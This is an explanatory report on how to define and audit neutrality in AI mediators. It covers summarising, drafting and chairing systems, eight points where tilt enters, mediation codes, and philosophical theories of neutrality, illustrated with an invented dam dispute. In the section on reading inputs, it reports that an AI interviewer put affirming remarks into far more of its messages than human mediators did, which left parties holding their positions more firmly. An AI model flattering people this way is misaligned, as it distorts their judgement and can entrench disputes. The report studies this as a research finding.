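# Neutrality in AI mediators: how to define it and how to audit it when values conflict

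## What an AI mediator does and where it can take sides

A mediator is a third party who helps people in a dispute look for an outcome they can all accept. Unlike a judge, a mediator cannot impose one. Mediators work mostly with words. They listen to each side, repeat back what it said, propose a text the sides might agree on, and decide who speaks next. An AI mediator is an AI system that does some of this work, by summarising what people in a dispute say, drafting common statements for them, or chairing their discussion. A party is a person or group with a stake in the dispute, whose position the mediator must handle.

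Most AI mediators run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls the raw model a "next-word prediction machine". Developers then train it further, on examples and on people's ratings, until it answers questions and follows instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all built this way. Such a model can take in almost any opinion in almost any phrasing. But nobody wrote down a rule for how it turns a hundred opinions into one paragraph, so nobody can read the rule to check whether the paragraph is fair.

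### Disputes about facts, shares and values

In an invented case, 100 residents of a valley disagree about whether to remove a dam. Forty-five are farmers who irrigate from its reservoir, 30 are conservationists who want the river to run freely, 15 speak for households that rely on the dam's cheap power, and 10 are members of an Indigenous community for whom the river is sacred. If everyone votes according to these interests in a yes-or-no vote, the dam stays by 60 to 40.

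Some of their disagreements are factual, such as how many salmon would return, if any, and how much electricity bills would rise. Evidence can settle these questions, at least in principle.

Some mediation is bargaining, where the parties want different things but can trade. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes an experiment with a nearly pure case, in which three roommates had to agree on chores, quiet hours and guests. One roommate preferred cleaning the bathroom and another the kitchen, so a deal could suit them both. The dam dispute also involves some bargaining, since the 15 households might well give up the dam if somebody else paid their power bills.

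The remaining kind of dispute is about values, and it would continue even if the parties agreed on all the facts, because they rank goods differently. A farmer and a conservationist can accept the same hydrology report and still disagree about whether a working farm matters more than a free river. The ten people for whom the river is sacred may take an offer of money as an insult. Real disputes usually mix these kinds, and a mediator that treats the sacred river as something to bargain over has adopted the view of those who think it has a price.

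### Summarising

The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, some of which draw more than 100,000 written responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to do the first reading. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's use in a live Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult first ran a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by subject, over all the answers to each question to produce a list of themes. Four officials merged, split and renamed themes until they were willing to sign off the list, and they found the work exhausting. A language model then matched every response to the themes on the list. Six reviewers checked the matches, at a median of 23 seconds per response, and left 60% of them unchanged. The result is a tally of how often each theme came up.

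Consult has since supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, according to the government's progress page *Innovation and prototyping*, and every central department should get access from 2027. For now there is a waitlist because demand exceeds capacity, according to the sign-up page *Consult* (2026). In its record of the tool, also titled *Consult*, the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) says officials should treat the tally as a first stage and then do their own analysis.

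In a private dispute, an AI can interview a party before summarising their views. Human mediators often talk to each party alone before the joint session, but a survey that Bergen and Kraus cite found that 34% of mediators had no substantive contact beforehand in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. Their system holds this conversation instead. One module chats with the party about preferences, trade-offs and how the other side might see things. Another estimates the party's priorities and mood, and a critic module checks each message before it is sent. A summary module then turns the transcript into a report for the human mediator who will run the session. Bergen and Kraus warn that such a report may misrepresent a party's interests, and the party may never see it.

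### Drafting a group statement

The best-known drafting system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) calls it a "caucus mediator", which meets each participant privately and then proposes a group statement, a text meant to express a position they might all accept. More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments, usually in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

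A round starts with a question and five minutes of private writing. Participants wrote between 10 and 200 words, 65 on average, and typically gave both a position and a reason. A language model then writes many candidate group statements (32, for instance), each combining the participants' opinions in a different way. Another language model, the "personalised reward model", uses one participant's opinion to predict how much that person would agree with one candidate statement. The researchers had trained it on the rankings of earlier participants. Sorting the predictions gives a predicted ranking of all the candidates for each participant.

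The machine then holds an election with the predicted rankings as ballots. It can count them by the Schulze method, which takes each pair of candidates, X and Y, and counts how many ballots rank X above Y and how many rank Y above X. The larger number is the strength of that win. A candidate that beats all the others wins the election. Sometimes no candidate does, because the majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The method then compares chains of wins, where a chain's strength is the strength of its weakest win. X ranks above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.

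The dam shows how this works. Suppose the model has written three candidates. "Keep" retains the dam and adds a fish passage. "Slow" removes it in ten years, after building new canals for the farms and restoring the riverbanks. "Fast" removes it within two years and pays the households' power bills. The predicted rankings, also invented, are these:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
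| 45 farmers | Keep | Slow | Fast |
| 30 conservationists | Slow | Fast | Keep |
| 15 from households on cheap power | Fast | Keep | Slow |
| 10 from the indigenous community | Fast | Slow | Keep |

Keep beats Slow by 60 to 40, Slow beats Fast by 75 to 25, and Fast beats Keep by 55 to 45, so the majorities form a cycle. Keep wins because it ranks above both other options when each chain of wins is measured by its weakest link. The chain from Keep through Slow to Fast has a strength of 60, while Fast's direct win over Keep has a strength of 55, so Keep ranks above Fast. Keep also ranks above Slow, because its direct win of 60 is stronger than the chain from Slow through Fast to Keep, which has a strength of 55.

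The counting rule also prevents near-identical texts from splitting the vote. This matters when a language model writes the candidates, because it can easily produce a dozen versions of much the same paragraph.

In the experiments, participants ranked several of the machine's statements themselves, and the same rule picked a winner. Each participant then wrote a private critique of the winner. The machine used the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to write revised statements, then predicted and counted the rankings again. Participants ranked the revised statements and chose between the old winner and the new one. They preferred the new one 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the cohort. The round took about 15 minutes. According to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the process to producing statements that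 people endorsed.

The Habermas Machine does not check facts. If the farmers overstate how much water the reservoir holds, the group statement may well repeat it.

### Chairing a live discussion

A summary or a draft can be corrected later, but a chair acts while people are talking, so an interruption affects the discussion immediately.

Stanford's *Online Deliberation Platform* sorts people into small video groups with an automated moderator. Organisers have used it for national events in Chile, Canada and the United States. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a 2021 event where nearly 1,000 Americans used the platform to discuss climate and energy policy in 104 groups. Speakers join a queue and get 45 seconds each. The software prompts people who have stayed silent, intervenes when language turns uncivil, and takes the group through an agenda of proposals, each with a few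 opening arguments for and against. It polls the group to find out whether a proposal has had enough discussion.

With language models, an AI chair can talk more. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of such a chair in five-minute text chats where three people discussed how to divide money among charities. One version mostly recapped what people had said. The other looked for problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons, and asked questions. Each posted about four messages per chat, compared with 14 from the humans, and each changed how much money some charities got.

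Some systems both draft statements and chair the discussion. *Beyond Moderation* tests "Dynamic Deliberation", a method in which an AI system writes consensus statements for participants to vote on between rounds of discussion. The Stanford Daily reports in *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* that a platform in Washington, DC also uses an AI agent to supply follow-up questions.

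### Where tilt can enter

Tilt is a repeatable difference, not permitted by the chosen definition of neutrality, in how a mediator treats or affects the parties. A single clumsy summary of the farmers' case is an error, but it may be tilt if their case is summarised clumsily every time and nobody else's is. The Habermas Machine did well on its designers' own fairness tests, but those tests compared statements with the opinions that participants had submitted, and a mediator can favour a side before then. There are eight places to look for tilt.

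1. The wording of the question. "Should we remove the dam?" and "Should the valley lose its reservoir?" ask about the same act. "What compensation should follow removal?" takes the removal for granted. For the 2024 experiments Tessler and colleagues had a language model generate questions, and vetted them down to about 5,500 that were unlikely to provoke offensive comments. That is a sensible precaution, but an inoffensive question can still lean.

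2. The choice of parties. If the organiser invites only people who pay the valley's water or power charges, some of the ten may never get a letter. Grouping matters too. A mediator that hears the conservationists and the indigenous community as a single "removal side" will tend to write down ecological reasons, because 30 of the 40 people on that side hold them.

3. The reading of inputs. Language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or in other languages, as Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026. In the dam election a small misreading is enough. Suppose the reward model gets the 15 households' first choice right but swaps their second and third. Slow now beats Keep by 55 to 45 and still beats Fast, so it wins outright, and the dam comes down. An interview can also change what there is to read. The first version of the interviewer that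 Bergen and Kraus built put affirming remarks into 36.6% of its messages, against 18.9% for human mediators, and the people it interviewed came away holding their issues slightly more important, while those who had talked to a human came away holding them less so. The experiment had only 38 participants, and new instructions brought the rate down to 16.8%. If every party gets the same flattery, the likely result is a more stubborn dispute, not a tilted one. If only some do, it is a different matter.

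4. The selection of points. In the Scottish consultation reviewers added the label "Other" to 14% of responses, mostly a sign that the response raised something the list of themes lacked, though some reviewers also used it by mistake or to mark a negative tone. They used the label 793 times and the language model 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they were also deleting the label "No Reason Given". At least some of these people had given a reason, and the software had filed it as none. Makinson and colleagues report that most of the missing themes had been on an earlier, longer list. A short list for the dam might have irrigation, wildlife and power bills on it, and then a resident who writes that the river is sacred has given no reason at all.

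5. The wording of the output. "Sacred" can turn into "culturally significant", and "cheap power" into "subsidised power". An editor could defend either change. When the Scottish officials altered a theme, an engineer used Consult itself to keep the tone neutral, which in effect made the model's idea of a neutral tone the standard.

6. The order. A tally sorts by frequency, so the ten come last every time. The top of the list can also be less stable than it looks. On one Scottish question the software counted 318 mentions of the leading theme and 277 of the runner-up; the reviewers put the runner-up first, by 329 to 250. Makinson and colleagues treat this as a move of one place, and so it is, but a minister who reads only the top line would get a different answer.

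7. The timing of interventions. Forty-five seconds each is equal time. It is also plenty for quoting an electricity price and very little for explaining why a river is sacred. A chair that recaps has to choose what to recap and when, and Parisi and colleagues saw in their transcripts that the AI facilitators often repeated outlying proposals, which may have turned them into anchors for the group. Seventy-one participants wanted the recapping version to interrupt less.

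8. The choice of the winning text. This depends on which candidates are on the ballot and on how the votes are counted. The Habermas Machine had no mechanism to make its candidates representative; its designers only made sure that it did not offer the same one twice. If the model never writes Slow, Fast beats Keep by 55 to 45. Put Slow back and replace the Schulze method with a Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and Slow wins with 115 points to 105 for Keep and 80 for Fast. So any of the three texts can come out as what the valley jointly accepts, and not one resident has changed their mind.

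## Neutrality as mediators define it

The kind of neutrality the mediator owed the parties determines whether any of these choices counts as tilt. Human mediators have argued for decades about what kind they owe, and have written part of their answer into professional codes.

### What the codes require

The American Bar Association, the American Arbitration Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution share a code for mediators of every kind, the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005). It requires impartiality, which it defines as freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice. A mediator who cannot be impartial must turn the case down, and one who stops being impartial during the mediation must withdraw. Mediators must also avoid conduct that gives the appearance of partiality, so a mediator can breach the code without favouring anyone.

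A participant's background, values, beliefs and performance in the session should not sway the mediator. In the dam dispute, the mediator should not think less of a resident for holding the river sacred or for explaining that belief badly.

Mediators must also look for conflicts of interest and disclose them, and may then continue only if all the parties agree. If the conflict might reasonably seem to undermine the mediation, they must withdraw even if everyone wants them to stay. One party may pay more of the fee than another, but the fee should not depend on the result. A software company that earned a bonus for every agreement its AI mediator produced would go against this standard. The code has no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts it.

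Family mediators have their own code, the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025). Under this code, impartiality also includes "a commitment to assist all participants", so a mediator who was unbiased but helped nobody would not meet the definition. A family mediator who discloses a conflict of interest also needs a signed waiver from the parties before continuing.

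The 2025 text replaces one from 2000. The foreword in *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (Erez-Navot, 2025), written by the law professor who served as reporter for the revision, lists the changes, including wider grounds for ending a mediation, more demanding training and more attention to what children want. The revision also adds a standard on technology, which the old text gave no guidance on. Its definition of technology includes artificial intelligence, large language models and algorithmic decision-making tools. Under this standard, mediators should get the parties' informed consent before using such a tool, explain its drawbacks and the alternatives, evaluate it regularly, and use it in a way that preserves impartiality.

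Almost all of these duties use the word "should", which means a mediator may depart from them only for a very strong reason. They are also written for a human mediator who uses the tool and is responsible for it. A mediator who had a language model summarise each spouse's position would need consent and periodic evaluations, but would have to work out alone what a biased summary looks like.

### Mayer's five elements

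A duty to be free of bias is hard to check until someone specifies where the bias would show. Bernie Mayer, a mediator and professor of conflict resolution, divides neutrality into structure, behaviour, emotion, perception and intention. A breach of each would leave different evidence. The examples below come from Mayer's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality* (2012), but most of the suggestions about evidence are this report's own.

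Structure means the mediator's connections and interests. Someone mediating a dispute over a dismissal is not neutral if the employer may offer them the vacant job, however fair-minded they are. A subtler case is a mediator who gets regular work from the large law firm on one side and will probably never see the small firm on the other side again. An auditor could find such ties in contracts, shareholdings and referral records without attending the mediation.

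Behaviour is what the mediator does. Telling one side the other's secret bottom line is a gross breach, but Mayer also counts avoiding eye contact with one party, letting one party speak far longer, and dwelling on a subject that matters to only one of them. A recording would show all of these. But Mayer doesn't believe that behaviour can be completely neutral. When a domineering party keeps interrupting a quieter one, the mediator helps one of them whether or not they step in. No mediator could meet a standard of neutrality of effect, which would require helping or hindering every party's view to the same degree.

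Emotion is harder to audit. Mediators like some parties more than others, and divorce mediators sometimes watch parents agree to arrangements that they think are bad for the children. If Mayer withdrew whenever he had such feelings, he would have little work left. An auditor couldn't tell from a mediator's honest admission of sympathy which party the mediator had favored in practice, because mediators who notice that they prefer one party often overcompensate and treat that party unfairly. The auditor would have to compare the mediator's conduct across many cases.

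Bias can also come from ordinary habits of thought. Burns (2008), in *Thinking About Fairness & Achieving Balance in Mediation*, discusses five: sorting people into categories, explaining why they act as they do, choosing metaphors, assuming what is normal, and framing the issue. Once people have put someone into a category, they tend to assume that person has the category's traits, whether or not that is true. The "removal side" in the dam dispute is one such category.

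Mayer holds that a mediator whom people perceive as biased is, to some extent, biased. An auditor can ask the parties whether they perceive bias, but people who dislike an outcome easily conclude that the process was unfair, so it is better to ask them both before and after they know the result.

That leaves intention, and Mayer thinks neutrality makes most sense as an aspiration. The evidence would be what the mediator set out to do and how they responded when somebody pointed out a lapse. For an AI mediator, this evidence includes the developer's written instructions to the model.

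### Helping the weaker speaker

In *Practice and Paradox*, Cobb and Rifkin (1991) used recordings of more than 30 community mediation sessions in Massachusetts and interviews with 15 mediators to argue that the usual idea of neutrality contains a paradox. Impartiality requires the mediator to be detached, but equidistance requires them to stay equally close to each party, which means moving towards a party who is struggling to tell their story. A mediator who rephrases a muddled account therefore gives up some detachment to maintain equidistance.

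This went badly in a small-claims mediation that *Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) analyses from videotape. A woman called Sheila in the paper said she had lent "Doreen" $250 and a CD player and never got them back. Sheila fidgeted and spoke hesitantly, while Doreen was calm and fluent. The researchers think the mediator took Sheila for the weaker speaker and tried to support her. The mediator asked Sheila questions that moved her story along and offered sympathy ("It must really frustrate you"), but invited Doreen to tell what happened "as she sees it" and began summaries of her account with "So you're saying". After both had told their stories, Sheila could add anything else, but Doreen could add only something "new". When Doreen talked about her five children and the stress Sheila was causing her, the mediator told her she was repeating herself. Doreen accused the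 mediator of favouring Sheila, they argued, and the mediator ended the session.

Nobody had accused this experienced mediator of bias before. Garcia and colleagues wanted to know why Doreen saw bias, and left open whether she was right. Still, an auditor could count the open invitations to continue, sceptical phrases and expressions of sympathy in a transcript. The researchers suggest telling both parties in advance that they may get different kinds of help, and perhaps asking each what help they need.

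It may also have mattered that Sheila went first. According to Garcia and colleagues, Cobb and Rifkin found that the party who tells their story first sets the moral terms of the session, with themselves in the right, and that mediators then treat the second party's story as a reply. One remedy is to let each party make a short statement before either tells their full story.

Feer (1992), in *On Toward a New Discourse for Mediation*, rejected the paradox, arguing that neutrality requires impartiality but not equidistance, and that without equidistance there is no contradiction. The argument is logically sound, but the muddled speaker still needs help. The 2005 standards cover this under the quality of the process, stating that if a party has difficulty understanding or taking part, the mediator should explore adjustments that would make it possible. On Feer's definition, a mediator has two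 duties that can conflict, rather than the single self-contradictory duty that Cobb and Rifkin saw. This is an improvement for someone writing a specification, because they can state which duty takes priority.

Another option is multipartiality, which Gaffney presents as a possible alternative in *Impartiality and Neutrality in Mediation*. A multipartial mediator takes every party's side instead of staying detached. Helping Sheila would then be part of the job, and Doreen's complaint would be that she didn't get her share of the help. The difficulty is that the mediator must judge what each party needs, and Doreen's composure made her look as if she needed nothing.

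### What parties notice

*Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session* (Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard, 2019) surveyed the parties and mediators from 35 real sessions at community mediation centres. It asked about symmetry (whether the mediator treats the parties equally) and transparency (whether the mediator explains what they have done or are about to do).

Parties overwhelmingly rated their mediators as neutral, and the mediators rated themselves even higher. Parties who perceived more symmetry or transparency also perceived more neutrality, and symmetry seemed to matter more. Of the two, only symmetry was correlated with satisfaction with the process. Perceived symmetry was not significantly correlated with the order in which parties spoke or how long each spoke.

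This last result is weak evidence against auditing neutrality by measuring talking time. If each session counts as one observation, a correlation among 35 sessions has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers also mention possible selection bias in their sample. The main findings link one opinion of the mediator to another, and a party who came away pleased may have rated the mediator highly on both symmetry and neutrality.

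### Does a mediator answer for the outcome?

The discussion so far has covered only the parties taking part in mediation, but Lawrence Susskind, a planning professor at MIT, was worried about people who were absent. *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (Susskind, 1981) compares disputes over land and water with the labour disputes on which mediators had modelled their role. A union and an employer know who the parties are, bargain repeatedly, and can ruin a bad mediator's career. An environmental dispute usually has many sides and happens once, and it may be unclear who should take part. The parties can reach a deal that pleases them all but harms public health or future generations. It can also set a precedent for people who had no say in it.

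One of Susskind's examples was the dispute over the Grayrocks dam. The dam went ahead, but mediation helped protect the Platte River habitat of whooping cranes, which could not take part in the negotiations.

Susskind therefore wanted environmental mediators to take responsibility for more than the parties' satisfaction. He thought they should be concerned about groups with little or no representation, long-term effects and precedents, and whether the parties have missed a deal that would leave them all better off. They should also ensure that agreements are fair.

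Joseph Stulberg, a law professor and mediator, answered that somebody with these duties is no longer a mediator. In *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* (1981), he objected most to Susskind's "mediator with clout", who is publicly committed to a particular outcome and has the power to push the parties towards it. Police officers and school principals settle disputes this way, sometimes very well. But a mediator relies on the parties to reveal information, such as their priorities and the trade-offs they could accept, which they will not share with someone who may use it against them. In the dam case, the farmers might tell a neutral mediator that they could live with Slow, but they would be foolish to tell one who was committed to removing the dam.

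In a later article, *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, Stulberg (2012) refines the point by separating neutrality from impartiality. He imagines a tenant who withholds rent because the landlord painted the walls white when she had asked for dark blue. In most American jurisdictions she would lose in court. A mediator who tells her to pay because that is the law is impartial, since any tenant in her position would hear the same. But this mediator isn't neutral, because he or she has decided what the outcome should be. A neutral mediator would have explored other options, for example whether the tenant could paint the flat blue herself and pay for repainting before she left. Stulberg regrets that the 2005 standards require only impartiality.

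His alternative is to put the demands of justice into the process. Stulberg takes a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. When two children share a cake, we know beforehand that equal slices are fair, and we judge a procedure by whether it delivers them. In what Rawls called pure procedural justice there is no such independent standard, and an outcome is fair because a fair procedure produced it. Stulberg thinks mediation can work like this if:

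- the parties are able to choose freely;
- nobody can sign away a fundamental freedom;
- the outcome could in principle be made public;
- the people it affects can take part and raise what matters to them;
- they have adequate information;
- people with deeply conflicting values can take part without giving those values up.

The fourth condition returns to the absent parties Susskind raised, and he and Stulberg are closer on this than their debate suggests. *Core Values of Dispute Resolution* (Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues, 2012) records that when the two met again in 2011, Susskind described asking the parties whether a group that stood to lose should be at the table. Stulberg could hardly object to the question, but they differ over what happens if the parties refuse. Stulberg gave the example of a negotiation between General Motors and the car workers' union, where closing a plant would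 hurt many people outside the room. He argued that even there, the mediator has no duty to represent those people or protect their interests.

The AFCC standards for family mediation take a position between the two. A mediator must help parents discuss the best interests of their child, who is often absent, and should consider stopping the mediation if the parents are about to sign something unconscionable or unsafe. But the mediator must never pressure them to settle.

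At the 2011 meeting, Mayer disagreed with both. He argued against Susskind that mediators don't have the power to ensure a fair or wise outcome, and against Stulberg that they can't avoid influencing the outcome, whatever they believe about neutrality. Mayer places most of the responsibility on the design of the system: who gets a seat, what safeguards there are, and how the process gives people a real voice. He also points out that in many cultures people would not turn to a disconnected outsider at all.

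Mayer's point about design still holds, but his objection to Susskind is weaker when the mediator is an AI system like the Habermas Machine, which both writes the proposals and narrows them down. A system with that much influence might protect absent parties, as Susskind wanted, but it could also impose its developer's idea of a wise outcome, which Stulberg feared.

### Can a biased mediator be more credible?

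Some mediators are openly partial on the issues. Wallace Warfield, who mediated racial conflicts for the US Justice Department's Community Relations Service, says in an interview on Civil Rights Mediation that many of the Service's staff "were not neutral about the issues". Warfield thought impartiality mattered more, and he describes it as "a sense of equidistance between parties". Stulberg would call this stance impartial but not neutral, while Cobb and Rifkin treat impartiality and equidistance as opposites. A specification that only asks an AI mediator to be "impartial" could therefore mean several things.

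Some international relations scholars even argue that bias can help. Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) sets out the reasoning, which also applies to the dam. Suppose the farmers can hold out for Keep or settle for Slow, and don't know whether the conservationists would go to court over Keep. On an invented scale, Keep is worth 10 to the farmers, Slow 6 and a lawsuit 0. They put the chance of a lawsuit at 30%. Holding out is then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, more than the 6 from settling, so they hold out.

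Suppose a mediator who knows the conservationists' plans warns the farmers that they will sue. If the mediator cares only about avoiding a lawsuit, he would give this warning whether or not it was true, so the farmers learn nothing from it and still hold out. If the farmers know that the mediator wants the best for them, they can believe the warning, because he would have told them if the conservationists were bluffing. They then settle for Slow when warned. Their average result rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, and nobody goes to court.

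Isak Svensson, in *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009), compared peace agreements in civil wars and found that those with biased mediators more often contained detailed institutional arrangements, such as power-sharing. Svensson suggests that neutral mediators hurry to end the war, while biased ones take care to protect their own side. But mediators aren't assigned to wars at random, so other differences between the conflicts may explain part of this pattern.

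Kydd's argument has limits even if it is right. The mediator's warnings are credible only to the side it favours. The conservationists would have little reason to trust a mediator that favoured the farmers, and even less to tell it whether they were bluffing. A government acting as mediator may find that out through its diplomats or spies, but a mediator in a valley mostly knows what people tell it. The bias also has to be known, because a hidden bias in a language model gives nobody a reason to believe it. And the argument is about information that helps people bargain, so it doesn't justify a biased summary of what the river means to the ten.

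### What an auditor would check at the dam

For an AI mediator at the dam, this tradition suggests the following checks.

| Check | Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Money and ties | Contracts, funding, fee terms | The farmers' irrigation company pays for the system, and the other parties don't know |
| Chance to be heard | Transcripts of interviews and discussions | Farmers "explain" and the ten "claim"; only farmers get open invitations to say more |
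| Help for weaker speakers | A log of extra help, with reasons | The system asks follow-up questions when a conservationist's answer is short, but not when one of the ten gives a short answer |
| First story | Summaries made with the accounts in a different order | Every summary adopts the terms of whichever account came first |
| Rewording | Each party's verdict on the new version of its own view | The ten would not sign "culturally significant" |
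| Absent parties | A list of people affected but not invited | Nobody asked whether residents downstream should take part |
| Perception | Questionnaires, with results for each party | One group's ratings are far below the rest |

The check on rewording needs care, because mediators reword things on purpose. In an example from Stulberg, an angry neighbour demands that a "young hoodlum" not play his stereo from 11 at night to 7 in the morning. The mediator drops the insult and passes this on as a proposal that he may play it from 7 in the morning to 11 at night. Stulberg's test is whether the new version is both faithful to what the party wants and easier for the other side to hear. Changing "sacred" to "culturally significant" may make a claim easier for the farmers to hear, but it loses what the speaker meant.

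Average questionnaire scores can hide a minority's low ratings. If 90 residents rate the mediator's fairness 4.5 out of 5 and the other ten rate it 1.5, the average is still 4.2.

Auditors from this tradition would disagree about how to assess the winning text. An auditor following Susskind would ask whether the text was fair and how it affected people downstream and later generations. One following Stulberg would examine the process but not the text. One following Mayer would ask who chose the participants, the candidate texts and the counting rule.

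All three would have to deal with the fact that residents in the dam election, unlike parties in ordinary mediation, can't refuse the outcome. Keep wins although 40 of the 100 residents rank it last. The codes let each party refuse any proposal, and this freedom is the main reason for trusting a process whose mediator can't be perfectly neutral.

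## Neutrality as political philosophers define it

Political philosophers have studied what neutrality would require of the state, whose decisions people can't refuse. They ask whether it should take sides between conceptions of the good, meaning people's views of what makes a life worth living.

The idea of state neutrality grew out of religious toleration. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* traces it from the conflicts between Catholics and Protestants in Western Europe to later disputes over contraception, divorce and same-sex relationships, where liberals wanted the state to stay out as it had come to stay out of theology.

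### One formula and four definitions

Gerald Gaus's *The Moral Foundations of Liberal Neutrality* (2022) defines neutrality in general terms. An act is neutral between the members of a set, with respect to a dispute, if it does not treat them differently on the basis of that dispute.

A user of the formula has to specify the set of people, the dispute and what counts as treating people differently. Changing the set can change whether a policy is neutral. Liberal Currents observes that a ban on pork would be neutral between Jews and Muslims, since both religions forbid eating it. The same ban is no longer neutral if the set also includes a Christian pig farmer. Naming the dispute limits the duty to that dispute, so a mediator who is neutral about the dam may still ask a shouting resident to stop.

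Most of the disagreement is about the word "treat". Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), describes policy-making as a sequence in which the state, with certain intentions, adopts a policy that it can expect to have certain effects. Different treatment could lie in the intentions, the policy or the effects, and an intention includes both a goal and a reason for pursuing it. This gives four definitions:

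- **Neutrality of aim.** The state breaches it by adopting a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful.
- **Neutrality of justification.** The state breaches it if its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgement about the value of a particular conception.
- **Neutrality of effect.** The state breaches it if a policy makes one conception more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, and the state does not offset this by changing the rivals' success to the same degree.
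- **Neutrality of treatment.** The state breaches it if its policies accommodate some conceptions more than others.

For a mediator, the parties' views take the place of conceptions of the good.

Suppose the AI mediator opens the joint session at the dam by asking every group what compensation it would accept if the decision went against it. The farmers welcome the question, because they would lose their water if the dam came down and want to know who would pay. The ten people for whom the river is sacred find the question insulting. The mediator recorded in its log that it started there because money is the easiest subject to agree on and an early agreement keeps people talking.

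### Aims and reasons

John Rawls accepted neutrality of aim and rejected neutrality of effect as impracticable. Under neutrality of aim, the state does nothing intended to favour one religious or moral outlook over another. If the log is accurate, the question about compensation meets this standard, because the mediator's aim was an early agreement rather than a better result for the farmers. The same question would have failed if the mediator had opened with it to make the ten walk out.

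Aims are hard to judge because an observer sees only the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) notes that officials' aims are not always visible and that one decision can have several motives. Liberal Currents goes further, arguing that states have no collective intentions because they are made up of competing interest groups. The same could be true of a company that builds an AI mediator, if its engineers want the mediator to be fair and its sales staff want it to close deals.

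An auditor can still look for a pattern. If the mediator opens with compensation whenever the largest party favors that subject, but never when only a small party does, the log becomes hard to believe. The alternative is to ignore aims and require a reason that the mediator can defend in public, which leads to neutrality of justification.

*The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes Charles Larmore's definition of neutral principles as those we can justify without appealing to the controversial views of the good life that we happen to hold. "Money is the easiest subject to agree on" seems to meet this definition if it is only a prediction, since it then ranks nobody's values. But the mediator may be predicting easy agreement because it assumes that money can compensate for every loss in the valley, which would mean it has already decided that the ten are wrong. An auditor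 could check by adding to the file that one group refuses to discuss money. A mediator that was only making a prediction should then start with a different subject.

Neutral reasons may also not be enough to settle anything. "An early agreement keeps people talking" supports opening with money, while "people should hear early what matters most to each group" supports opening with the river, and neither assumes that anyone's values are better. German states faced this problem after the country's Constitutional Court ruled in 2003 on a Muslim teacher who wanted to wear a headscarf at work. Freedom of religion was a neutral reason to allow the headscarf, and the secular character of public office was a neutral reason to ban it. Some states banned all religious symbols for teachers and others allowed them, and critics attacked both solutions as not neutral.

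Defenders can reply that shared reasons only have to rule out some options, and that people can choose among the rest in some other way. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) accepts laws whose content is not neutral if the state can justify them publicly. In the dam dispute, the mediator could let the residents choose between the two openings, or draw lots. It could not open with money on the grounds that reverence for a river is superstition.

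Patten objects instead that neutral reasons can support plainly partisan acts. Legislators might make the majority's religion official without any opinion on whether it is true, because they expect citizens to respect the state more if they associate it with their own church. They want a more effective state, and their reason ranks no religion above another. Yet a state with an official church is the standard example of a state that isn't neutral. A mediator would pass the test in the same way if it always began with the farmers' favourite subject because 45 people can wreck the talks and ten can't.

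The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a repair to this definition, which adds that the state may not pursue neutral ends by promoting some acceptable conceptions of the good over others. The official church then no longer counts as neutral, and neither does the mediator that keeps the farmers in the talks by favouring their subject. The repair works, but the auditor must again consider the mediator's aims to know whether it was using favouritism as a means.

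### Ackerman's rule for conversation

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, turned neutrality of justification into a rule about what people may say. Under his 1980 rule, people who hold power may not defend it by claiming that their conception of the good is better than a fellow citizen's, or that they are superior to a fellow citizen. He later described a broader practice of conversational restraint, in which citizens who disagree about a moral truth take it off the agenda and look for premises they share.

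Such restraint burdens some people more than others. A farmer can say "we would lose our water and our income" without making a moral claim. One of the ten who says "it is wrong to dam this river, because it is sacred" is making one that the farmers reject. To comply, they would have to say something like "the river is important to us", which turns an obligation into a preference and leaves out most of what they meant.

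Jürgen Habermas, after whom the Habermas Machine is named, proposed limits on the reasons citizens can appeal to, and these raise a similar worry. According to *Inclusion and accountability in the public sphere* (The Immanent Frame, 2008), his limits would bar religious citizens from appealing to religious reasons that deny the authority of science, and secular citizens from appealing to reasons that deny the possible truth of religion. The writer is secular and would like everyone to accept the authority of science, but doesn't see how that makes accepting it a moral duty.

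Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders argued that a preference for calm, orderly argument helps people who already have status and education. According to Scudder (2015), in *Don't cut off difference to spite deliberation*, critics attack three features of deliberative democracy, namely its reliance on argument, its goal of consensus, and the unequal conditions in which people deliberate.

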